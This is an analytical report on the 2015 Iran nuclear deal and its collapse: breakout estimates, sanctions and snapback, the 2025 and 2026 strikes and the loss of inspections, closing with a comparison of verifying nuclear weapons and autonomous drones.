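Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as a benchmark for one bomb, and producing that much at weapons grade from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. Each of Iran's old centrifuges did about 0.9 units a year.

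- **Before the deal**, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running, which did 9,000 units a year. It also had tonnes of uranium already at reactor grade. Most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so Iran needed only about 1,000 more units for a bomb. That would take six weeks, plus the time to rearrange the plant's pipework.
- **Under the deal**, 5,060 centrifuges did about 4,550 units a year. Iran would have used up the permitted 300 kg and then had to start from natural uranium. It needed about 4,400 units, which would take just under 12 months.

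Iran would still have been less than three months from having enough material for a bomb if it had cut only its centrifuges, and about six months away if it had cut only its stockpile.

Pauly calls the choice of a one-year breakout time somewhat arbitrary. American officials thought a year was long enough for them to detect a rush for the bomb and destroy the plants. The figure covers only the time needed to produce the material, and Iran would still have had to build a weapon. It also assumes that Iran would use plants the inspectors were watching. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* considers a secret plant more likely, because the IAEA would almost certainly notice misuse of the known ones. Monitoring ore and rotors did more to guard against a secret plant than the limit of 5,060 centrifuges did, because Iran would have needed secret supplies of both ore and rotors.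 The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* also points out that breakout time measures "technical capacity and capability, not intent".

### What Iran received

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and the Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions lapsed the same day (UN Security Council, 2016). Europe ended its oil embargo and let Iranian banks back into SWIFT.

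The United States gave up less. It stopped applying its secondary sanctions, so foreign companies could trade with Iran again, but most American companies still could not, with exceptions for goods such as passenger aircraft, carpets and food. It also kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights. Obama suspended the nuclear sanctions with waivers but left the laws in place, and his administration promised to ask Congress to end some of them after eight years. UN restrictions on conventional arms lasted until October 2020 and those on missile technology until October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025).

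Iran's economy grew by 13.4 percent in 2016, mostly because it could sell oil again. But foreign banks remained nervous, because American regulators had fined some of them billions of dollars and American officials had spent years warning that the Revolutionary Guards, a military force still under sanctions, were involved in businesses throughout Iran. Richard Nephew, who had helped to run the sanctions, later doubted that the warnings had been worth it. Khamenei complained that Iran still had trouble with banks and with bringing its money home.

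### Snapback

The Americans and Europeans worried that Iran would get sanctions relief and then cheat. New UN sanctions would need nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto, so Russia or China could easily protect Iran. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure, known as snapback, under which a veto could restore the earlier UN sanctions instead of blocking them. The procedure appears in the JCPOA and in Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015.

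1. A participant that thinks another is breaking the deal complains to the joint commission, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers can take another 15 days. A three-member advisory board can also give an opinion, which binds nobody, and the commission then has five days to consider it.
3. If the complaining state is still unsatisfied and considers the breach significant, it notifies the Security Council.
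4. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
5. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight on the thirtieth day.

If France complained and the other 14 members all voted to keep the sanctions relief, France could veto the resolution and the sanctions would return. Russia and China could not prevent this, because blocking the resolution would also bring the sanctions back. Germany could start the process too, although it has no veto. The European Union could not, and a document that the UN Security Council (2020) circulated argues that the drafters wrote "participant State" precisely to exclude it.

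The states that wanted snapback could use it only by risking the whole deal, because Iran had warned in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Snapback was also due to lapse with Resolution 2231 in October 2025, more than five years before the limits on enrichment and stockpiles ended. Britain, France and Germany triggered it seven weeks before that deadline. Iran had no comparable way to enforce the deal. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the commission and then stop keeping its own.

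Even on the day of the vote, the parties described the bargain differently, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) shows. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, stressed inspections and the "snapback" provision for restoring sanctions. Russia's ambassador spoke of reciprocity and the removal of sanctions. Iran's ambassador said that nobody had ever shown Iran's programme to be anything but peaceful.

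### Why Iran agreed in 2015

Sanctions explain why Iran wanted a deal, but Iran had turned down earlier offers while under sanctions. Pauly thinks it accepted this time because it had better reason to expect relief if it complied. In his terms, the Obama administration had reduced the assurance dilemma, in which building up a threat makes the promise to lift it harder to believe.

Sanctions on Iran had accumulated since 1979 over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as the nuclear programme, and Iranian negotiators feared that Washington would lift a nuclear sanction and reimpose it under another name. Obama limited the talks to the nuclear issue, but the negotiators still had to argue over which sanctions counted as nuclear. The United States had officially blacklisted Iran's central bank for money laundering, although the real target was the nuclear programme. If the blacklisting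 had stayed fully in force, Iran could have sold oil but hardly been able to collect the money. The two sides compromised by keeping the blacklisting in name but freeing the bank's foreign assets and reconnecting it to SWIFT. The UN resolutions also mixed nuclear and missile sanctions, and the wording that separated them was the last part of the deal the negotiators settled.

Congress was a second danger, because it could pass new sanctions whatever Obama promised. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders saying that a future president could cancel the deal "with the stroke of a pen". The White House could not prevent a congressional review, so it negotiated the terms of one. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed in May by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. It let the deal stand unless Congress passed a resolution against it by 17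 September. Obama could veto such a resolution, so opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers to block the deal, and they never got a resolution through the Senate.

Israel might also have attacked Iran whatever Iran agreed to. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, pressed for a strike between 2010 and 2012, but its military and intelligence chiefs objected. The United States refused to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs Israel needed, and showed Israeli officials its own plans and the 30,000-pound bomb it was improving for use against Fordow. It also sent senior officials to Israel so often that one of them would probably have been there during an attack. By the autumn of 2012, talk of an imminent strike had died down.

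Pauly's evidence is strongest on the separation of demands, because the Iranians fought for it and the results are in the text of the deal. The evidence about Israel is weaker. The secret talks began as Israel's debate was winding down, but the European oil embargo took full effect that same summer. Colin Kahl, then an adviser to Vice President Biden, told Pauly that the Iranians assumed Israel would attack only with American permission. If so, they had less reason to care what Israel decided on its own.

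Pauly also plays down the American concession on enrichment, because in 2006 the six powers had already raised the possibility of allowing it. But the 2006 offer required Iran to stop its centrifuges first, while in 2013 Iran could keep them running during negotiations. Rouhani could defend the 2013 terms at home much more easily.

### Whether Iran complied

From January 2016 until the United States left the deal in May 2018, the IAEA's quarterly reports showed that Iran kept uranium enrichment within the 3.67 percent limit and its stockpile below 300 kg. Twice in 2016 Iran held slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, and both times it sent the excess abroad. The deal gives 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, so the two sides could argue over whether the excess was a violation.

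President Trump, who had called the deal the "worst deal ever", at first certified to Congress that Iran was complying. Kahl told Congress in 2023 that breakout time had been 12 months in 2018, according to the International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the IAEA first found Iran exceeding the main limits in July 2019, more than a year after the American withdrawal.

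This is good evidence about the places inspectors were watching, but weaker evidence about weapons research, which a few scientists can do with computers in an ordinary office.

### The argument over the deal

Critics objected most to the expiry dates. BICOM, a pro-Israel research group in London, argued that the April 2015 framework made Iran a legitimate "threshold state". Once the limits ended, Iran could build as many centrifuges as it liked and cut its breakout time to almost zero. It would also have better centrifuges, because the deal let it test advanced models from the start and begin making parts for them after eight years.

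Defenders replied that Iran was already two or three months from a bomb's worth of uranium, so 10 or 15 years of delay was a large gain. Iran would also still be bound afterwards by the NPT, ordinary safeguards and the ban on work towards a nuclear explosive. But the critics were right that the deal postponed the question of how much enrichment Iran could have. By the 2030s Iran might have been able to produce material for a bomb in weeks, with only inspectors and the threat of an attack to stop it. The delay was worth most to people who expected Iran's government, its aims or its relations with the United States to change in the meantime.

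The deal also placed no limits on Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in Lebanon, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and sanctions relief gave Iran more money for both. Defenders answered that the missiles and armed groups would be more dangerous if Iran had the bomb. Another possible reply, based on Pauly's account, is that a wider deal would have been harder to reach. But because the deal left out missiles and armed groups, Congress and Israel, which cared a great deal about both, had little reason to support it.

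The third complaint was that inspectors could not be sure Iran's past weapons work had stopped if Iran would not say what it had done. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterwards. Iran admitted almost nothing. It let inspectors take samples from a building at Parchin, a military site where they suspected it had tested explosives, but by then the suspected test chamber was gone and the building had been refurbished. The samples contradicted Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals. The six powers went ahead with the deal anyway.

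American negotiators thought they already knew what Iran would confess. In their view, a confession would have added little, and demanding one could have ended the talks. Jake Sullivan, one of the negotiators, told Pauly that the Iranians "knew that we knew". Pauly adds that this made concessions safer for Iran because they would reveal nothing new, although he has no document showing that the Americans shared their evidence with Iran.

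The claim was partly tested in January 2018, when Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole about 55,000 pages of files on the weapons programme. Pauly compared the published files with the IAEA's reports up to 2015 and found that they mostly added detail. The new findings were that Iran had received more foreign help than was known, and that a tunnel complex at Parchin was meant for shaping uranium into bomb cores. Israel chose which files to release and wanted to discredit the deal, so it had good reason to publish the biggest surprises. But Iran still had its bomb designs more than a decade after it shut the project down, which suggests it had not given up the idea of building a bomb.

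### No treaty and no promise of safety

The JCPOA was not a treaty, which would have needed 67 votes in the Senate that Obama did not have. In the text, the commitments on both sides are called "voluntary measures", and on sanctions the United States promised only its "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal. The review act had protected the deal from Congress, but the next president could still withdraw. According to Nephew, the Iranians asked what would happen if a Republican won. The Americans answered that presidents usually keep their predecessors' agreements, and that the rest of the world would blame the United States if one did not. Iran was relying on Europe, Russia and China to make a withdrawal damaging for the United States. Nobody seems to have expected how easily American secondary sanctions could scare their companies away from Iran.

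Iran also received no promise that it would not be attacked, though it had wanted one for years. A letter that reached Washington in 2003, apparently from Iran's government, asked the United States to stop supporting a change of regime. In 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said that security assurances were "not on the table". Sullivan recalled that the Iranians asked again during the final negotiations and, he believed, wanted wording that covered Israel as well. In the JCPOA, the parties only reaffirm their commitment to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. Ukraine had at least received a written promise that Russia would not use force against it. The United States was unlikely to give Iran such a promise, because it valued the year of breakout time partly as a period in which it could bomb Iran.

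## How the Iran deal collapsed, and what force achieved

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal with Iran, although Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected, as critics had in 2015, that the limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He restored the American sanctions within six months and expected the pressure to produce a better agreement.

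### Maximum pressure

The administration called its policy "maximum pressure". Two weeks after the withdrawal, the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands, including that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, admit its past weapons work, pull its forces out of Syria and end its support for Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. Iran would get full sanctions relief only if it met every demand, so it had little to gain by meeting only the nuclear ones. Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand instead.

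The sanctions did great damage to Iran's economy, but Iran did not accept Pompeo's list of demands. Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in early 2018 and only a few hundred thousand by late 2019. European governments opposed the American policy, but their companies left Iran anyway because they could not afford to lose their American business. Britain, France and Germany set up a payments company, INSTEX, to get around the sanctions, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

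### From 3.67 percent to 60 percent

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while it waited for Europe to make up the lost trade. In May 2019 it announced that it would abandon the limits in stages, but return to them if it got the promised relief. That July it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and on enrichment, and in November it restarted enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020, two days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran dropped the limit on centrifuges.

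Iran's larger steps came after sabotage and assassination. In November 2020 assassins, probably working for Israel, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's secret weapons project. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and an end to the wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. The enrichment began in January 2021, and the inspections stopped in February. In April an explosion damaged the plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within a week was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above what a power reactor needs.

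The IAEA's reports show how the stockpile grew. The weights below are for uranium alone, which puts the deal's limit at about 203 kg.

| Date | Total enriched uranium (kg) | Enriched to 60 percent (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 372 | 0 |
| May 2021 | 3,241 | 2 |
| November 2022 | 3,674 | 62 |
| November 2024 | 6,604 | 182 |
| May 2025 | 9,248 | 409 |
| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 | 441 |

By 2021 the IAEA could only estimate Iran's total stockpile of enriched uranium because Iran had cut back its access, Punja reported in *IAEA estimates Iran's enriched uranium stockpile despite challenges*. The last figure for uranium enriched to 60 percent, 440.9 kg, also includes an estimate for the final days before Israel attacked, according to Euronews (2025).

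The IAEA counts about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so 440.9 kg is enough for ten. Enriching natural uranium to weapons grade takes about 5,400 separative work units for one bomb, but starting from 60 percent takes only about 60 units. In May 2025 American intelligence put Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week, compared with a year under the deal.

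Supporters of the deal blame the withdrawal for this growth, and the timing supports them, because Iran broke no major limit until a year after Trump left the deal. Opponents answer that most of the growth came after January 2021, when President Biden was offering to return to the deal and Chinese refineries were buying more Iranian oil. Biden's offer did not slow Iran down, but neither did further pressure. When the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran responded by speeding up production at Fordow, and its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent more than doubled in the next six months.

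### The talks of 2021 and 2022

American and Iranian officials began indirect talks in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages between them. The talks stopped in June, when Iranians elected a harder-line president, Ebrahim Raisi. They were due to resume on 29 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. By March 2022 the two sides had drafted most of an agreement, but Russia then delayed the talks by demanding that the new sanctions over Ukraine not affect its trade with Iran.

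Iran also wanted the United States to stop listing the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, which Biden refused to do. It wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. And it wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave the deal again under the next president, which Biden had no power to give. The European Union circulated what it called a final text in August, but Iran's reply reopened several points. That autumn Iran's police and soldiers killed hundreds of protesters, and Russia began firing Iranian drones at Ukrainian cities. After that, few people in Washington wanted to be seen making a deal with Tehran.

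### The strikes of June 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. In April, Trump opened new talks with Iran through Oman, and his negotiators eventually insisted that Iran give up enrichment completely. By then Iran had become easier to attack, because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and had destroyed many of Iran's air defences in October 2024.

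On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, two days before the next round of talks with the Americans. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The bombs were designed for targets like Fordow. The fighting stopped on 24 June, after twelve days.

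IAEA inspectors last checked Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium a few days before the first strikes, the agency reported, and have not seen it since. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, citing its own security and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Iran kept inspectors out of the most important sites, though they did return to many that the bombing had missed, as the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that November (IAEA, 2025).

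### Snapback in use

Snapback, the veto-proof procedure for restoring UN sanctions, was due to expire in October 2025. The United States had tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but almost every other member of the Security Council said it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, started the procedure on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed with Grossi on new rules for inspections, but the three governments thought this was not enough.

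On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief. It received four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own promises to Iran after 2018 and had skipped the steps for settling disputes. In October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, they joined Iran in declaring that it had ended. Europe restored its oil embargo and its restrictions on banks, but China, which was buying about nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports, kept buying them.

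The drafters of the 2015 deal had kept Russia and China from blocking a decision, but no voting rule could make either country enforce UN sanctions, which each government carries out through its own laws. Both had voted to sanction Iran in 2006, but Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes how they voted against reporting Iran to the Council again in September 2026. The agency's board approved the measure 23 to 3, with eight abstentions.

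### The war of 2026

On 27 February 2026 the IAEA asked again for access, calling inspections "indispensable and urgent", and said that success in the American-Iranian negotiations would help. The agency and Western governments believed that most of the 440.9 kg was intact, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA Report Says Iran Must Allow Inspections, Points at Isfahan* (2026). The next day, for the second time in nine months, the United States and Israel attacked Iran while Washington was negotiating with it.

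The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and many senior commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. The bombing again hit nuclear sites, including a heavy-water plant, a uranium-processing plant and a centrifuge factory at Karaj. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

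A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. Iran's state news agency published the text, which China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) summarises. Each side promised not to use or threaten force against the other, which gave Iran the written promise it had failed to get in 2015. The United States would lift its naval blockade and allow oil sales, and Iran would reopen the strait and leave its nuclear programme as it was. They would then negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. At a minimum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision.

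The memorandum left almost everything else about the nuclear programme to the later talks, including whether Iran could enrich uranium. The Carnegie Endowment argued that nearly 25 years of diplomacy with Iran had shown that vagueness is "a recipe for failure", and that a precise agreement works better even if it is more permissive. The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal.

The promises about force and shipping did not hold either. The two sides are still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and the American blockade is in place. In December an Iranian naval commander said that traffic through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

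### Where things stood in December 2026

In September Iran gave the United States a seven-condition plan for reopening the strait and starting nuclear talks. Washington accepted some of the conditions, but Mohsen Rezaei, who now leads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the reply inadequate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that the two governments were still in quiet contact in early November. On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had been handling the talks, to work on crime and corruption in American cities instead. The Arms Control Association judges in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) that he does not plan to focus on an agreement, although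 many saw the midterm elections as a public rejection of the war. It also thinks he is unlikely to escalate, because both parties would probably object.

The day after Trump's post, the IAEA circulated its latest report, which focused on the Isfahan enrichment plant that inspectors had planned to visit on the day the first war began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels where Iran stored much of its uranium enriched to 60 percent. Satellite images show vehicles coming and going at the entrance, which may be moving uranium or only clearing rubble.

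The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, but by November they had not seen it for seventeen months (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only the Russian-fuelled power reactor at Bushehr, in September.

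Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring under "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president, particularly against its nuclear sites. It said it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this stonewalling, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

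Rezaei also repeated in November that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 6 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview that Iran did not trust the United States but would negotiate if it saw sincere intentions (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). A day later the head of Iran's nuclear agency said that the supreme leader had not authorised talks, that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, and that Iran would rebuild its damaged plants (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

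### Why Iran could not rely on an American promise

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a deal to a fight but fail to reach one because one side cannot convince the other that it will keep its word later. Obama meant to keep the 2015 deal, but he could not commit his successor to it. A treaty would have helped less than people often suppose, since presidents have also withdrawn from treaties, including two major arms control treaties with Moscow, in 2002 and 2019. Neither the Security Council's endorsement nor the prospect of blame from allies stopped Trump from withdrawing.

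Even the risk of a withdrawal reduces a deal's value. If every presidential election brought a one-in-three chance that the winner would cancel the deal, it would have a 44 percent chance of surviving two elections and a 30 percent chance of surviving three. An oil company that needs ten years to recover its investment would probably stay away, so Iran would get less trade than the deal allows even while Washington kept every promise.

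Iran can protect itself by making only concessions that it can reverse. Under the 2015 deal it stored most of its centrifuges instead of destroying them, so it could retaliate in 2019. The argument over where its uranium should go is also about reversibility. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in 2015. If Washington broke a new deal, Iran could not easily get such a shipment back, but it could enrich diluted uranium again. That possibility worries the United States, which wants concessions that Iran cannot reverse.

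The new memorandum repeated the weaknesses of the old deal. American officials said it would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). It also provided for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final agreement, much as Resolution 2231 had endorsed the last one.

Two attacks during negotiations have made the problem worse. Giving in makes sense for Iran only if it makes another war much less likely, and Iran has little reason to expect that from the government that bombed it.

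Defenders of the attacks can answer that Iran was not complying in 2025. It had hundreds of kilograms of uranium with no convincing civilian purpose and had blocked an IAEA investigation for years, so other states might conclude only that they should not do the same. This is a fair defense of the bombing, but the 2018 withdrawal is harder to defend, because Iran was then keeping the limits and lost the promised sanctions relief anyway. The distrust is also mutual. Iran had hidden Natanz, Fordow and its weapons research, so American officials had good reason to doubt that it would declare everything now.

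### What earlier attacks achieved

Israel first bombed another country's nuclear programme on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq never got plutonium from the reactor, France did not rebuild it, and Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The attack looks like a success on these facts.

The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different conclusion in a 2011 article that drew on Iraqi sources. Before the attack, Iraq's nuclear work lacked direction, and there was no clear decision to build a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to use it that way. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme based on enriched uranium. Common estimates put Iraq's nuclear staff at about 400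 before the attack and about 7,000 by the end of the decade. Saddam might have sought a bomb anyway, since he was at war with Iran, but the attack moved the work out of a reactor that foreigners could watch and into buildings they did not know about. American aircraft missed much of the programme in the 1991 war, and inspectors later found and dismantled what was left.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is a better case for force. Syria had a single, unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help, and did not replace it. A civil war began there four years later, so nobody knows whether Syria would have tried again.

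Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked beyond these famous cases in a 2010 article, using data on attacks and plans to attack from 1941 to 2000. They found that a state is more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if the two countries have fought before, if the country with the programme is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies are very different. This makes it hard to measure what attacks achieve, because governments target the programmes that frighten them most, which often belong to the rulers who most want a bomb. If those programmes later resume, the reason may be the ruler's determination rather than the attack.

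*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models the decision to attack. One state works on a bomb, and its rival can see the progress only imperfectly. Unless they reach a deal, the rival waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent, because an earlier war might prove unnecessary. When the programme advances and whether the rival notices are matters of chance, so the state may build a bomb undetected, or the rival may attack a programme that was not close to producing one.

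An example with Velia, the imaginary small state, shows why inspections matter here. Velia has a secret programme with a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the last step before a bomb. War would do its neighbour 4 units of harm and a Velian bomb would do it 10, so the neighbour attacks once it thinks the chance that Velia has reached the last step is above 40 percent. If inspectors are in Velia, the neighbour can wait until they see that step. Without them, it has to rely on the calculated chance, which is 20 percent after one year, 36 percent after two and 49 percent after three. It therefore attacks in the third year, and in slightly more than half of such cases Velia has not reached the last step.

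Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring, or measures that slow a nuclear programme down, can encourage states to start one. This is probably because a rival with good information can wait before acting, which makes the early stages of a programme safer. The finding is a reason not to treat inspections as a complete answer, though a state that already has enough 60 percent enriched uranium for ten bombs is past those early stages.

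The model fits June 2025 fairly well, because Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was growing quickly and its breakout time was down to days. It fits February 2026 less well, because the two governments attacked when Iran had no enrichment plant that outsiders knew to be working. Poor information may have made the governments more afraid, or they may have had aims beyond the nuclear programme.

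### Whether force worked against Iran

The attacks of June 2025 put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute concluded that they left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). In May 2026 the institute found that the second war had seriously set back work on the weapon itself by destroying facilities and killing the people who ran them (Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, 2026). Trump still defends the decision, and told reporters in November that "long term, it's the only answer". His supporters can add that Iran had been days from having enough material for a bomb, and that eighteen months later there is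 no sign that it has a bomb.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. All these estimates depend on what survived. Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) argues against force on the grounds that key materials and technology survived in 2025 and that the second war did not fundamentally change the situation.

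The surviving uranium matters more than the number of destroyed centrifuges. At about 5 separative work units a year each, 174 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could turn uranium enriched to 60 percent into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about four weeks. That is less than one percent of the number the institute counted as lost, and they would fit in a small building. Iran would also need to recover the uranium, set up the machines and make the metal core of a bomb. Inspectors lost track in 2021 of how many centrifuges Iran was making, so nobody outside the country can say whether it still has 174.

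Iran has also begun to dig and repair. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme. It may be too deep for American bombs to destroy. The institute's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) shows that, between the two wars, workers at Isfahan re-roofed one damaged building and cleared a way into another. Iran also appeared to replace its lost weapons faster than expected in those months, according to Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU*. If the United States and Israel rely on force alone, they will probably have to use it again, against deeper targets and with less information each time.

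The loss of inspectors is the clearest harm from the attacks. Until June 2025 they regularly visited Natanz and Fordow, as Grossi noted in a November 2024 statement (IAEA, 2024), and they knew almost exactly how much of the most dangerous nuclear material Iran had. Iran shares the responsibility, because it had already reduced their access before the attacks and chose to keep them out afterwards. But it had let them into the enrichment plants through years of sanctions and sabotage, and it stopped only after the bombing.

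It is harder to say whether the attacks made Iran want a bomb more. Its lawmakers are debating withdrawal from the NPT, and Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead. Iran's leaders have also seen that being close to a bomb did not protect them. They could conclude that they should have finished one, as some of them now argue, or that trying to would bring another attack before it was ready. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in October that Iran was not seeking nuclear weapons. Iran has not visibly rushed towards a bomb, which is some evidence for the second conclusion, but such an effort could be hidden. Saddam's enlarged programme grew for most of a decade after the attack on Osirak, and outsiders learned its full size only when inspectors went in after the 1991 war.

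## Detecting and denying autonomous weapons, compared with nuclear weapons

Until June 2025, inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and the governments that later bombed Iran's nuclear sites knew where to find them. A government trying to keep a rival from getting autonomous weapons would have much less to look for. The table compares a country's first nuclear bomb with one of the cheaper autonomous weapons, a small attack drone that carries its own target-recognition software.

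| What helps enforcement | Nuclear bomb | Small autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | None. The motors, batteries, cameras and processors are ordinary goods |
| Large facilities | A few enrichment or reprocessing plants | Workshops and electronics factories |
| Time between decision and weapon | Usually years | Months to write and test the software, minutes to install it |
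| High cost | Often billions of dollars for a programme | Hundreds or thousands of dollars for a drone |
| Few suppliers | Seven governments founded the exporters' club | Dozens of governments and a great many private firms |
| Separation from civilian use | The plants also make reactor fuel, but little else | The same parts and similar software serve farming, filming and delivery |

The physicist Jürgen Altmann estimates that around 40 countries own armed drones and around 30 make or develop them (Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*). Nearly all of these drones still need a human operator to choose the target, but a country that can build one already has most of what it needs to build an autonomous version.

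Some autonomous weapons would be much harder to build. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes a hypothetical American fighter jet in 2050 that flies and fights by itself. To build its own, a rival would need test ranges, factories, trained crews and probably radiation-hardened chips, and spies could look for all of these. Stealing the software might take only a hard drive, but software written for one aircraft's engines and weapons might be useless in another. So the comparison with nuclear weapons fits the largest and most expensive autonomous weapons best.

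### The same drone with different software

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be identical in everything except their software, so an inspector cannot tell from a drone's wings, engine and bomb racks whether a person or the software chooses the target. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack by itself. Even if an army let inspectors read the control program, it could load a different one after they left.

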